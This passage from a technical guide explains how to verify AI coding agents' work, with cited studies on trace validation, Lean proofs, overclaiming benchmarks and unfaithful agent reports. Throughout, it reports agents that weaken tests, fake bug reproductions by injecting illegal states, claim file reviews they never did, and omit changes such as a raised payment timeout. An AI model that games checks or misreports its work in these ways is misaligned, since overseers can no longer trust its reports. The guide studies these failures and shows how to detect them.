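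An agent can contaminate this kind of evidence by editing the tests. Counting skipped and deleted tests isn't enough, since an agent can keep a test and weaken what it checks. If `before-port` marks the last commit before the work began, this command lists every changed test file:

```
git diff --stat before-port -- test/
```

Each file on the list needs a reason. For the test with 25,000 levels, a good reason exists.

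### Comparing two programs on the same input

Differential testing gives two programs the same generated inputs and reports any on which their outputs differ, so nobody has to work out the correct outputs in advance. The leftover byte in Bun makes a good example. In UTF-16, most characters take two bytes, and a file can start with a two-byte marker. These seven bytes fit Sumner's description of the fault:

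```
FF FE     48 00   69 00   21
marker    H       i       one byte left over
```

The old Bun would return "Hi" for input of this form, while the port crashed. This difference doesn't show which program is right, since one could reasonably argue that damaged text should produce an error message. The team restored the old behavior of ignoring the byte.

As in property-based testing, whether the test finds the fault depends heavily on how the inputs are generated. With random bytes, only about one input in 131,000 would start with this marker and have a byte left over. A generator that always writes the marker first would expose the fault with about half of its inputs.

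Once both programs run, each comparison takes little effort. Most of the work is in sorting the differences, because two correct programs may word an error differently or list the same items in another order. A filter can remove harmless differences before anyone looks at them, but if the builder writes the filter, it can also remove differences that matter.

A trusted program can also help locate a fault. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks, for just under $20,000. With a large set of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failure. But compiling Linux was one huge task, so the agents all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes.

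Carlini's solution relied on GCC, a long-established compiler. A script compiled most of the Linux kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, the script could switch some of those files to GCC and try again.

Suppose there are 1,024 files and the new compiler compiles exactly one of them incorrectly. Each trial can halve the number of files that could be at fault, so ten trials find the file, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Since the agents had different random shares of the files, they could work on different bugs. The method fails when two files work separately but not together, so Carlini needed a further search for such pairs.

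The finished compiler could build a working Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. The project also shows two ways a reference program can lose its independence.

The first problem is that the new program may call the reference it is being checked against. Starting Linux on ordinary PC processors requires some very compact code that the agents' compiler couldn't produce, so it calls GCC, the reference, for that part. Carlini discloses this. A team that compared the two compilers on that code would be comparing GCC with itself and would always find agreement. Running the new program on a machine without the reference installed prevents the problem.

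The second is that the model may have learned from the reference. The agents had no internet access, but Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, points out that the code of GCC and of LLVM, another widely used compiler, was in Claude's training data. Lattner, who has spent much of his career on compilers, thinks Claude in effect translated large parts of both. The new compiler could therefore repeat an old mistake of GCC's, and a comparison with GCC would miss it.

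Lattner also found design choices that seem aimed at passing the tests, and he says the project's bug list appears to confirm that the compiler does poorly outside them. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a compiler written by the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, did clearly worse on hidden tests than on visible ones. Checking against a good reference program therefore still requires inputs that the builder hasn't seen.

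### Checking a description against recorded runs

New software has no older version to compare it with, but recordings of it running can show whether a description of what it does is true. In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents write such descriptions for software in which several computers or processor threads act at once. The order of events in these systems varies from run to run, and some faults appear only in orders that ordinary tests seldom produce.

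The descriptions are formal models in TLA+, a language for stating which states a system can be in and which steps can lead from one to another. An invariant is a condition that has to hold in every state. A program called TLC, a model checker, explores the states that the model can reach and reports any that break an invariant. One cycle of Specula works like this:

1. Agents read the code, its documentation and past bug reports. They write the invariants and the model, and have to cite evidence for each invariant.
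2. They add recording statements to the real code and run it. The result is a trace, which lists the events and the state of the system after each one.
3. TLC replays the trace in the model. If the model doesn't allow something that really happened, an agent has to correct the model or the recording.
4. TLC searches the model for states that break an invariant.
5. For each violation, an agent writes a test that tries to force the same sequence of events in the real software.

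The third step, trace validation, compares a document with the code more strictly than any search for outdated names. An agent can still cheat by making the model so permissive that any trace fits, though the fourth step limits this.

In one case, Specula was modelling a part of the database Kudu that keeps identical logs on several computers. To make a trace fit, an agent changed the model so that a computer receiving new entries always overwrote the end of its log. The trace then passed, but TLC found that a delayed message could now erase an entry the system had already guaranteed to keep. In the correct repair, the computer removes entries only if they conflict with the new ones.

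In symbols, let *R* be everything the real system can do, *T* the recorded part of it, *M* everything the model allows and *S* everything that respects the invariants. The two checks are

*T* ⊆ *M* and *M* ⊆ *S*

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Together they show that the recorded runs were safe. To show that every possible run is safe (*R* ⊆ *S*), the model would have to allow everything the real system can do (*R* ⊆ *M*), and no finite collection of traces can show that. TLC's search also has limits of time and depth. Cheng and colleagues accept that a fault can stay hidden if the model leaves out the behaviour behind it.

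They have used Specula on 48 systems and say they found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They reported 89 to the developers, who have confirmed 68 (76%) and fixed 24. One confirmed bug was in a GCC library, where a rare order of events left every thread waiting for another and the program stopped for good. The bug had been there for at least five years, so even a program that others use as a reference can have undiscovered bugs.

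Cheng and colleagues report no false positives, because agents reproduced every reported bug in the real code. A reproduction shows that the software can break the invariant, but the developers may still consider the behaviour correct. MongoDB's developers, for example, have not yet confirmed any of the 15 new bugs found there. The 76% is better evidence, although it covers only the bugs the researchers chose to report, and developers may not have responded to all of those yet.

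Of the violations that reached the fifth step, 47.5% were real bugs, and in 48.8% the agents concluded that the model or an invariant was wrong. A team that skipped this step would have sent developers about one false alarm for every real bug.

A complete check with Specula took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57 per system, with a range of $19 to $168. On five of the systems, Claude Opus 4.8 found 62 bugs with Specula, 3 with only the standard tools for TLA+, and 2 with neither. Specula cost about 5 to 37 times as much as the unaided model. People still had to review the results, which took an hour and a half for the two bugs in one run on the GCC library.

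Several steps still rest on an agent's judgement:

- An agent decides what the model includes. If it omits a behaviour that matters, TLC can't find the fault.
- An agent decides what counts as correct. For 87% of the invariants, the cited evidence included the code or its comments, while only 20% had support from documentation or published literature. If the code and its comments share a mistake, the invariant may repeat it.
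- An agent decides what to blame when an invariant fails. It can change the model, change the invariant or report a bug.

Agents revised invariants in 36 of the 48 systems. In one network program, an invariant originally prohibited two gateways from both being on standby. TLC found legitimate exceptions four times in a row, and the agent corrected the invariant each time. An agent that wrongly excused a real fault would leave much the same record, a violation followed by a weaker invariant. Reviewers should therefore read the list of revised invariants as well as the list of bugs.

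Agents can also fake the reproduction of a bug. Specula's instructions forbid putting the software into an illegal state by hand. When the researchers used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the last step. The agent discarded 33 of them after honest attempts to reproduce them, but for the other six it injected an illegal state into the running system to make the bug appear. The researchers saw no such cases with Opus 4.8. A test that reproduces a bug is convincing only if the conditions it creates could arise from real use or a real failure.

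### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover all runs, while tests and traces cover only particular ones. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a statement and a proof that a computer can check step by step. If the check succeeds, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms (basic assumptions) that the author used. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so an agent can write all of it.

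The checker can't tell whether the statement is the one that people wanted. Suppose the invented shop wants a proof that it never refunds more than a customer paid, and an agent produces this:

```
theorem never_refunds_too_much (paid refunded : Nat) :
    0 ≤ paid - refunded := Nat.zero_le _
```

The theorem is true whatever the shop does, although it appears to show that the shop's refunds never leave a negative amount. `Nat` stands for the whole numbers from zero upwards, and Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero, so 5 − 9 gives 0. The shop's program doesn't appear in the theorem. A useful theorem would be that the total refunded by the program is at most the amount paid (`refunded ≤ paid`), and proving that would require facts about the program.

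Putting in a case that ought to break the rule exposes the mistake. With 5 paid and 9 refunded, the agent's statement still holds, so it can't express the rule. A person can do this without reading the proof at all. What a person does have to read is the final statement and every definition it uses, since an agent can leave a theorem's wording alone and change the meaning of a word in it. It also helps to run this command:

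```
#print axioms never_refunds_too_much
```

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. If the author writes `sorry` in place of a missing part of the proof, Lean accepts the proof with only a warning, but the list then includes `sorryAx`.

OpenAI used such checks on a large scale in its mathematics release of 6 October 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to a model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Many came with Lean versions of their proofs. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could have issues.

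OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper that also affected two related ones. A proof checker is very good at catching such errors if someone has formalized the argument. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Errors in a paper's statement or citations can remain even when a correct Lean proof accompanies it, because the checker checks only the Lean code.

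About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority of results, which no computer has checked.

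A paper can also differ from the Lean proof published with it. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

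This is a form of documentation drift. The paper describes a different proof from the one in the Lean code, which the computer checked, so anyone who reads the paper to understand the result is reading an argument that the computer hasn't checked. The same can happen in a software project if an agent proves one statement and reports another in its summary.

Formalising a proof can be quick. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took 88 hours to produce the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. People also need time to compare the formal statement with the intended one, and someone has to be answerable for that comparison. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of results, states that OpenAI staff helped to formalise the proofs and that they take responsibility for the proofs' correctness. In a software project,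 a person should approve the formal statement before an agent starts on the proof, as with any other specification. Even a formal statement that matches the specification will repeat any omissions or wrong assumptions about the world that the specification contains.

### When there is no outside source

A team that thinks it has no outside source should first look for records of people doing the same job. The shop could run last year's returns through its new program and compare the answers with what staff decided. The program's builder had no influence on those decisions, but staff make mistakes too, so someone needs to check each difference.

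Without such records, it may still be possible to say how two outputs should relate, even if nobody knows what either output should be. Testers call this a metamorphic relation. They take a valid input *x*, change it in a chosen way to get *t*(*x*), and check that some relation *Q* holds between the two outputs:

*Q*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*t*(*x*)))

The properties in earlier sections mostly concerned a single run of a program, whereas this compares two. The shop's returns policy counts from delivery, for example, so moving the order date should never change the answer. The builder's program wrongly counts from the order:

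| Run | Ordered | Delivered | Return requested | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 June | 5 June | 3 July | Refused, 32 days after the order |
| Second | 4 June | 5 June | 3 July | Accepted, 29 days after the order |

The answers differ, so the program is wrong. The tester only had to know that the order date is irrelevant, not that the limit is 30 days. But a program with a limit of 40 days from delivery would pass this test.

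Checking a relation can also reveal a question that nobody has asked. Refunding an order in three equal parts should return the same amount as refunding it all at once. For an order of 20.00, rounding down gives three refunds of 6.66, which total 19.98. Rounding to the nearest cent gives three refunds of 6.67, which total 20.01, more than the customer paid. Neither of the rounding rules that the shop's agents disagreed about gives the correct total. The last refund has to make up the difference, and the owner should say so in the specification.

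The method is most useful where no single correct answer exists. Nobody can say exactly which products the shop's search should return for "blue mug", or in what order, but adding a price limit should never bring in a product that was missing from the complete results without it. A tester who has no GCC to compare a compiler against could add code that never runs to a program and check that the compiled program still produces the same output.

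A program can satisfy many relations and still be useless. For example, one that refuses every return passes the test with the order dates because it gives the same answer both times. The tests therefore also need at least a few known answers. The shop's owner could work out ten cases by hand, including returns on day 30 and day 31, before seeing the program's answers, and keep these cases where the builder can't read them.

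An agent that has seen only the specification can draft a list of relations, and the owner can remove any that don't hold in the business. If the owner can't confirm any relation or supply a worked example, the project's documents should record the behaviour as unverified, so that a later agent doesn't take a passing test as proof that the behaviour is correct.

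## Comparing an agent's report with what it did

An agent usually ends a job with a short report. People often accept the work because of that report, and a later agent may read the same sentences in a progress log and build on them, as the shop's agents did with the rounding rule. The report therefore needs checking like any other document, and it is one of the easier ones to check because the session leaves behind a transcript, the output of any tests and a repository.

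Suppose the invented shop's owner asks an agent to review the 40 files of the payment code and fix whatever is wrong. The agent reports:

```
All 40 files reviewed, tests pass, change committed.
```

The owner needs to find out whether the agent took the actions it reported, whether they had the reported effect, and whether the report leaves out anything important. For example, the agent may have made the commit it reported, but the commit may contain only half of the fix. Or everything in the report may be true, but it may omit that the agent raised a time limit to make a test pass.

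### Whether the agent took the reported actions

File reviews suit the first question well because a file's text either reached the agent or didn't. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review jobs, together called OverclaimBench. One job was to vet 240 mathematical proofs, and another was to decide whether a payments service of 221 files was ready for release. The material fit in the context window of every proprietary model, so length didn't force those agents to skip files.

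The researchers counted a file as opened if the output of a tool call contained at least one line that appears in no other file. A file name in a folder listing didn't count. For each incomplete review, they used a language model to classify whether the agent claimed full coverage in its report, admitted the gap or didn't mention it.

An agent overclaims if it says it read a file that it never opened. A reviewer can check this by comparing the files the agent claims to have read with the files it opened, without deciding whether the agent lied, forgot or lost track, or whether its review reached the right conclusions.

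| What the agent did | Runs, of 1,140 | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened without saying so | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and their reports were misleading in 80.4% of those runs (the last two rows of the table). Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports misled by omission. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

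Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The difference came from which lines had reached the agents, not from the false claim. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when any were missing. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, but their readers knew that part of the work remained.

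Even among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. An agent can also read a file without checking it properly. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step correctly, without noting the change, and approved the proof.

The researchers also tested whether it helps to hand parts of a review to subagents (helper agents that report to the main one). Six of the models did 600 runs with subagents forbidden and 600 with subagents required.

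| | Forbidden | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, among all 600 runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The last row follows from the two above it. Delegation reduced the number of misleading reports because more reviews were complete. But when a review was incomplete, its reader was less likely to learn that it was. The main agent may pass on its helpers' claims without checking them. Anthropic acknowledges that its model Opus 5 can do this.

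These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The language model that classified the reports was consistent (a single verdict matched the majority of eight 97.7% of the time), though this doesn't show that people would agree with it.

A test with much smaller jobs found less misreporting. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counted final messages that left out a destructive command, hardly mentioned the agent's edits, or claimed that tests had passed when the agent had run none. Most of the 14 configurations produced no such messages in 18 runs. Claude Code produced them in two runs and Gemini CLI in five.

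### Whether the actions had the reported effect

An agent can do exactly what it says and still be wrong about the result. These cases come from real sessions:

| What the agent did | What it reported | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes, passed 225 tests and pushed a branch | "Done" | It pushed to the main repository, but the pull request used a contributor's copy |
| Pushed a fix and saw a healthy status | "deployed and healthy" | The status belonged to an older version |
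| Tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real program | The plugin should "start normally" | With the real program, it hung |
| Kept one line of a code checker's output | "All clean" | The line showed that the checker had run, not that it had found nothing |

The last case resembles the pyflow command that ran no tests but appeared to succeed. In all four cases, the evidence was real but was about something other than the claim.

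For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues collected claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. They found the claims through *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which studied 20,574 real sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the problems between developers and agents.

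Admitted mistakes can't show how common such claims are, because users have to notice them first. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one unfaithful claim. They call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish. Some of these claims may therefore have been true, but the figure also leaves out claims that the records couldn't settle. All the sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the sessions may not be typical.

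After a user challenged a claim, resolving the dispute took a median of three user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes.

A model can do some of this checking. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the report and the transcript and asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of the ones they had identified. Their own detector, FaithDetector, uses the same model with instructions on which kinds of mismatch to look for. It found 87.0%, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were ones the researchers had also identified. They warn that the detector and their labels may share errors. One of the detector's false alarms was a claim that installing a project's packages had created a certain file, which that command normally does.

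### Whether the report left out anything important

Reports have to be short, so an omission isn't a fault in itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions from the collection that Yang and colleagues also used. For the 5,115 sessions with both a usable report and a log of the agent's actions, they calculated

share mentioned = actions that some claim in the report refers to ÷ all actions

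On average, reports mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions, or about one in eleven. This figure is low largely because each claim could match at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. A report with four claims about 59 actions can't score above 4 ÷ 59, or about 7%, however accurate it is. The average is higher because of short sessions. "All 40 files reviewed" would count as mentioning one action even if the agent had read every file. A report is false if it contradicts the record, and it can mislead if a reader would draw a wrong conclusion from what it omits, but leaving out 39 routine file reads does neither.

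Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims the log supported. Fixed rules settled 45.2% of the claims, and a language model judged most of the others. To check the model, the researchers judged 99 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. Their verdicts matched the model's on only 55 claims. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model accepted 67% of these claims, and the researchers accepted 36%.

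Because of this failed check, the researchers draw no conclusion from the overall finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support, and that number can't be treated as the rate of false claims. The figure of one action in eleven is more reliable, although the same model did some of the matching. An overly generous judge will usually credit a report with too many actions, and the limit of one action per claim keeps the share low regardless of the judge. The figure shows that reports are brief but doesn't measure whether they are honest.

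The hand check found some clearly unsupported claims. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. Reports also resembled the agent's stated plan more closely when the agent had departed further from that plan, though this was on a coarse measure that compares only types of action. A report that matches the plan in the working notes may therefore just repeat the plan.

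*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' reports omit things that matter. It drew 4,799 questions from the full records of 37 coding tasks, asking about the state of the work, such as what had failed and which risks remained. A model answered each question twice, getting 52.0% right from the agents' reports and 92.7% from the full record. For 30 tasks in which the finished repair passed hidden tests, the final scores were still 57.1% and 91.9%.

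In one task, an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, found that its fix could cause a server error when someone with a certain kind of custom user account changed their password. The error would appear on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. The agent didn't convey this in its reports. More often, agents mentioned the relevant issue but gave too little detail to answer the question. Two people who checked a sample classified more than half of the missing information this way.

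When the researchers asked the agents directly, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, so it is worth asking an agent which attempts failed, what it changed beyond the request and what it did not test. But the researchers' questions came from the full record, and someone who has only the report may not know what to ask. The agent's answers are also new claims, so they need the same checks as the report.

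### Letting outside evidence decide when the work is done

An agent also implies that the job is finished when it stops working. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, the benchmark used for the earlier results on skill files. The share of tasks the agents claimed to have completed was 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points higher than the share that officially passed.

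The paper treats every valid run as ending in a claim of completion, so this gap should equal the failure rate. It does for only three of the seven models, which makes the other four figures hard to interpret. For the three that match, the gap measures how often agents stopped with work that failed the official tests, not how often they wrote something false.

Their system, SpecHarness, takes the decision to finish away from the agent:

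1. A language model reads the task, the skill files and the visible workspace, and lists the requirements with a link to the source of each.
2. Each mandatory requirement that a program can reliably check becomes an obligation. Vague or subjective ones remain advice.
3. The agent works much as usual and can ask to finish, but it can't mark an obligation as met.
4. A checking program inspects the actual result and returns "passed", "failed" or "error". An error settles nothing.
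5. If a relevant file changes after the check, the result becomes "stale". If the system can't establish which version the result belongs to, it becomes "unknown". Both require a new check.
6. The job can end only when every mandatory obligation has a current pass.

The fifth step matters because agents often edit something after their last test run. In 248 trials, the researchers changed a file or another input after a check had passed, and SpecHarness withdrew every affected result. With this step switched off, SpecHarness still counted the outdated results in all 248 trials.

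With SpecHarness, the average pass rate across the seven models rose from 61.1% to 73.1%. The share of runs that were accepted even though the work failed the official tests fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. SpecHarness used 1.53 times as many tokens as the unaided agents and took 1.24 times as long, not counting the work of writing the obligations and testing the checking programs.

SpecHarness also told agents what had failed and let them repair it, while the unaided agents got no feedback, so some of the gain in the pass rate probably comes from those repairs. A comparison using only GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer to isolating the effect of the record that only evidence can change. Without that record, the pass rate fell from 85.1% to 81.6%, but wrongly accepted runs rose from 6.9% to 25.3%. The record therefore seems to do more to stop bad work from being accepted than to improve the work.

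A model still writes the obligations, so a person should approve the list before work starts, as with a Verification Contract.

### Checking one report claim by claim

The shop can check its agent's three claims without such a system if it kept the transcript. As *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out, this kind of log shows what happened in a session but not the outcome, so the shop also needs the repository and a fresh test run.

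For "all 40 files reviewed", this script applies the OverclaimBench method. It assumes that somebody has saved the tool results as plain text and checked out the version of the code that the agent started from:

```python
from collections import Counter
from pathlib import Path

shown = Path("tool-results.txt").read_text()
files = {p: {line.strip() for line in p.read_text().splitlines()}
         for p in Path("src/payments").rglob("*.ts")}
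count = Counter(line for lines in files.values() for line in lines)

print(len(files), "files")
for p, lines in files.items():
    if not any(len(x) > 20 and count[x] == 1 and x in shown for x in lines):
        print("no sign of", p)
```

Suppose the script checks 40 files and finds no sign of three of them, `fees.ts`, `tax.ts` and `vouchers.ts`, in the transcript. Somebody should then search the transcript for these three by hand, because a very short file may have no line that the script can use. If they aren't there, the claim is false. For the other 37, the transcript shows that text from the files reached the agent, but not how carefully the agent considered it.

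"Tests pass" needs a version as well as a result. The transcript contains a full run with 413 passes, but the agent edited the refund code after that run and then committed. The owner's developer therefore runs the tests again on a clean copy of the commit:

```
git worktree add --detach ../check 8d20f4b
cd ../check
pnpm install --frozen-lockfile
pnpm test
```

This time 409 tests pass and three can't connect to the payment provider's practice system. That makes 412 tests, one fewer than in the agent's run.

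The check of "change committed" explains the missing test. The developer runs these commands in the agent's original folder, where `before-review` marks the starting commit:

```
git status --short
git diff --stat before-review 8d20f4b
```

The first command lists a new refund test that the agent wrote but never committed. The second shows that the commit contains the fix. It also lists a settings file that the report doesn't mention, in which the agent raised the time limit for payments from 5 to 60 seconds. According to the transcript, it did this after a test timed out. The omission is important because customers may now wait a minute before they see an error.

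| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened all 40 files | Transcript: text from 37 | False |
| It reviewed those 37 carefully | Transcript: shows only what it opened | Could not be checked |
| The tests passed before the last edit | Test output: 413 passes | True |
| The tests pass on the committed version | New run: 409 passes | True for 409 |
| | New run: 3 tests had no connection | Could not be checked |
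| The commit contains the fix | Repository: the fix is there | True |
| The commit contains all the agent's work | Repository: the new test is not in it | False |

"Could not be checked" must be a separate result, just as a test runner should separate "could not run" from "failed". Counting the three tests that could not connect as passes would be no better than counting them as failures, because it would assure the owner of something nobody had checked. Yang and colleagues also kept a separate category for such cases, and left 56 of the 395 challenged claims they collected in it because the records weren't enough to settle them. The result should include what is missing, so that someone can repeat the three tests when the practice system is back.

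The developer can then correct the report before anyone copies it into the progress log:

```
Opened 37 of 40 files. Not opened: fees.ts, tax.ts, vouchers.ts.
Commit 8d20f4b: 409 tests pass, 3 could not reach the payment provider.
The new refund test is not committed.
Payment time limit raised from 5 to 60 seconds after a test timed out.
The owner has not approved this.
```

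## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Before a change to the shop's software is merged, the owner may have a verifier's test results, a corrected report and a comparison with the old program. Somebody still has to accept the change, reject it or investigate further, knowing that every check misses some faults and blocks some good work.

### What a second check adds

Suppose agents propose 100 changes, of which 10 are faulty. A check that catches 85% of faults, about the rate of the builder's own tests in Sion and April's experiment, leaves 1.5 faulty changes on average:

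10 × (1 − 0.85) = 1.5

If a second check is equally good and its misses are independent of the first check's, it leaves 10 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.2 faults. If it misses exactly the same faults as the first check, it leaves 1.5. The second check catches 85% of all faults in both cases, so that rate doesn't measure what the second check adds. The useful measure is the share it catches of the faults the first check missed, which is 85% in the first case and zero in the second.

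A second check also blocks more sound changes. If each check independently blocks 5% of the 90 sound changes, one check blocks 4.5 and two block 90 × (1 − 0.95²), or about 9. If the checks also miss faulty changes independently, the two would block about 10 faulty changes, so nearly half of the changes they blocked would be sound.

A team can avoid much of this waste if a person looks at the changes on which the checks disagree:

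| Results | Faulty changes | Sound changes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks pass | 0.2 | 81.2 | Accept |
| One passes and one fails | 2.6 | 8.6 | Look further |
| Both checks fail | 7.2 | 0.2 | Reject |

The person then examines about 11 changes instead of 100. This assumes the checks' errors are independent. If both checks miss the same faults, an average of 1.5 faulty changes pass both and nobody examines them.

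The table counts the checks like votes, which is reasonable only until somebody investigates the disagreement. If a tester can repeatedly make the shop charge a customer twice, no number of passing tests outweighs that. When checks disagree, the person should therefore start by trying to reproduce the failure.

A team can estimate the overlap by running both checks on the same seeded faults. Suppose each check misses 6 of 40 faults. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss about 6 × 6 ÷ 40 = 0.9 faults. If they actually miss 4 of the same faults, the second check catches only 2 of the 6 that the first missed, and the 1.5 faulty changes fall to 1.0. The estimate is rough because the counts are small, and the real benefit could be smaller because seeded faults may be easier to catch than a builder's own misreading.

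Whether another check is worth running also depends on what a fault would cost. As a rough rule, it is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the change is still faulty, *d* is the share of the remaining faults that the check would catch, *L* is the cost of a fault, and *c* is the cost of the check, including its false alarms. After the first check, 1.5 of the 87 changes that passed are faulty, so *p* is 1.7%. If a fault in the payment code costs the shop $2,000 on average, an independent second check saves about $29 per change. For a help page where a mistake costs $50, it saves 73 cents. A second check that costs $10 is worth running on the payment code but not on the help page. If the second check misses the same faults as the first, *d* is zero and it isn't worth running on either.

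### What expert reviewers add

People who know a project can judge things that its tests don't cover. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025. Most of the changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real repairs. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

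The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged in the past, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 34% ÷ 68% = 50%. Acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score after this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

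Some of the rejected changes worked but didn't meet the project's standards or were needlessly long. Others didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a fault.

These figures describe older models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards.

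The 68% figure is also a reason for caution about human review. The maintainers turned down almost a third of the changes that their projects had once accepted, although they rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being ready. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about finishing touches.

Automated scores can also be too low. OpenAI points out that tests taken from pull requests are sometimes too strict because they were written for one particular solution. But when METR had maintainers check changes that failed the tests on 27 issues, only one issue had a valid solution among those changes.

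Expert judgement matters even more when a task has no fixed answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded what the agents wrote as they would a conference submission.

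The agents did all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and supplied code that reproduced every result. But the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They called one agent's reasoning a "proof by example" because the agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could.

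Rerunning the code could not have revealed that mistake. The papers' faults were in the choice of data and the conclusions the agents drew from it. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers.

AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts while the others were much more critical, and both agents cited the favourable verdict in their final reports. In a software project, the builder should therefore have no say in which results reach the person who decides.

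The experiment can't show how accurate the AI reviewers were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. To test a check, a team needs to run it on correct changes as well as faulty ones.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that agents had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all of the same failures.

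### How much people can review

Grading of this kind takes experts days, and few teams have time to do it for every change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. In the paper's more cautious model, AI use is associated with a 1.46-fold increase.

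The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Human review became less common and less thorough:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

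The share that people approved without a comment stayed at about half.

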